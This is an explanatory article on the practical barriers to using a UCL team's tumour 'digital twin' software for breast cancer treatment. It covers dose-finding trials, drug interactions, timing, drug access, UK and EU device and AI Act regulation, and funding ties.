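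Researchers usually look for a safe dose in a small phase 1 trial. In one common design, three patients receive a low dose. If none has a serious side effect, the next three receive a higher dose. If one does, three more receive the same dose. The researchers stop increasing the dose once two patients at the same level have had serious side effects. Even a short trial may take a year or more, and its result applies only to the combination it tested.

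This is hard to reconcile with the idea of a treatment designed for one person, because if the twins proposed 12 different combinations for 12 patients, each might need its own dose study before anyone could take it safely. A more practical approach would be to give the program a short list of drugs that doctors already know how to combine with current chemotherapy and pembrolizumab. The list would exclude some of the unexpected options that Fisher hopes for, but the hospital could act on whatever the program chose.

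Khusainov points out that the patient's other medicines and general health matter too. For instance, some antifungal drugs slow the breakdown of olaparib in the liver, so a normal dose can build up to a harmful level. Pharmacists already check for such interactions. Hospitals may eventually also use a model like the leukaemia twin in *Mapping the future of medicine through digital twins*, alongside a tumour twin, to estimate whether a patient's bone marrow would tolerate the side effects of another drug.

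### Time and access to drugs

The simulation may take only seconds, but the hospital first has to send the biopsy to a laboratory, sequence it and interpret the results. Suppose this takes six weeks and the patient starts chemotherapy two weeks after the biopsy. The suggestion would arrive four weeks into treatment, during the second of the four carboplatin cycles, so a drug meant to work alongside carboplatin could be used in only the last two. Delaying chemotherapy would solve this, but few doctors would want to leave a fast-growing cancer untreated while they waited.

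SAFIR02 had more time because its patients, who had metastatic cancer, received several cycles of chemotherapy while the laboratory analysed their tumours, before getting the matched drug. Doctors could follow a similar timetable in early TNBC if they used the twins to choose treatment after surgery for patients with remaining cancer. That use would need a different test, because the published one concerned the result at surgery. The cells left after chemotherapy may also differ from those in the first biopsy.

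A patient might not be able to get the drug even if the twin's proposal arrived in time. Doctors in the UK may prescribe a licensed drug for an unlicensed use if they judge that the patient needs it, but they take on more responsibility for the decision. The NHS does not routinely pay for such uses of expensive cancer drugs, and a doctor who asks for an exception must show that the patient's case is unusual. If a drug has no licence at all, the patient generally has to join a trial or rely on the manufacturer to supply it.

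The Dutch Drug Rediscovery Protocol offers one way around this. Manufacturers supply approved drugs for patients whose tumours have a matching alteration but who fall outside the drug's licence. Van der Velden, Hoes and colleagues (2019) report in *The Drug Rediscovery protocol facilitates the expanded use of existing anticancer drugs* that 34% of the first 215 patients benefited, meaning their cancer shrank or stayed stable for at least 16 weeks. The programme groups patients with the same cancer, alteration and drug, and stops a group early if nobody benefits. Single-drug proposals from the twins could fit this system, but combinations unique to one patient could not, because the groups would never fill.

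### Regulation in the UK and the EU

In both the UK and the EU, software generally counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to guide the diagnosis or treatment of individual patients. Because classification depends on intended use, the team can study the twins in research without selling them as a device. Calling them an aid, as Fisher does, would not exempt them from the rules in a clinic. The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), usually treats decision-support software as a device if it applies automated reasoning, even a simple calculation.

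Great Britain still regulates medical devices under rules from 2002 that were not written with software like this in mind. Makers of many kinds of software and laboratory test can declare for themselves that their products meet the requirements. The MHRA plans to require outside assessment of more high-risk software. Since June 2025, makers have had stricter duties to monitor devices in use and report serious incidents.

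EU law is more demanding. The twins would probably fall under its regulation on in vitro diagnostic devices, which also applies in Northern Ireland, because they use data from a tumour sample to predict a response to treatment. Tests that guide the choice of a cancer drug are generally in class C, the second-highest of four risk classes, and an independent body must assess them before they are sold. The maker must provide evidence that the biological link the test relies on is valid, that the test measures accurately and that its results are correct for patients like those it is meant for. A hospital can make and use its own device under lighter rules, but it must justify doing so if an equivalent product is on the market.

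The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for medical AI that needs an independent assessment. Its definition of AI includes systems that draw conclusions from encoded knowledge as well as those that learn from data, so it probably covers a logical network. The definition excludes programs that only carry out operations according to rules set entirely by people. The twins' makers could try to claim this exception, although their program works out consequences that nobody wrote down in advance.

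Under the Act, makers must keep detailed records, manage risks and design the product so that people can oversee it. They must also help users stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's output. The experiments with clinicians suggest that this is a danger. The Act as first adopted would apply these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to August 2028.

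Readable rules let researchers correct a mistake in the network in minutes, which is one of their main advantages, but regulation could also delay the use of the corrected program. The correction may change the advice for patients whom the mistake never affected, so the maker has to check the program again and may need a new assessment. Approval of the software would not license the drugs it suggests, which would need separate evidence of safety and benefit.

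### Funding and company ties

Healthcare Today, Khusainov and Yesil do not name the study's funders or report its authors' declared interests. Readers should check the paper for both, because a company with rights in the software would gain from favourable results, and a drug manufacturer would gain if the program often recommended its products.

A press release that jotup.co reposted in October 2022 announced that Promatix and Fisher's laboratory were developing algorithms for CipherPro, Promatix's proprietary software for finding cancer drugs in large databanks. The agreement went through UCL Consultants, which arranges outside work for the university's academics. The release does not connect CipherPro with the breast cancer twins, and the collaboration is not evidence that Promatix has rights to them.

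PARTNER also had commercial support. AstraZeneca, which makes olaparib, supplied the drug and helped fund the trial. The reported results still showed that olaparib had not helped most patients, which is some reassurance about the data the UCL team used.

Turning the twins into a medical device might well require a company, because universities seldom have the staff to maintain software for hospitals and monitor its safety. The company could have a reason to keep the network secret. If it did, doctors and outside researchers would be unable to read the rules, and being able to read them is the main reason the program's makers give for trusting it. A hospital or regulator could prevent this by requiring the company to publish the full network as a condition of use.
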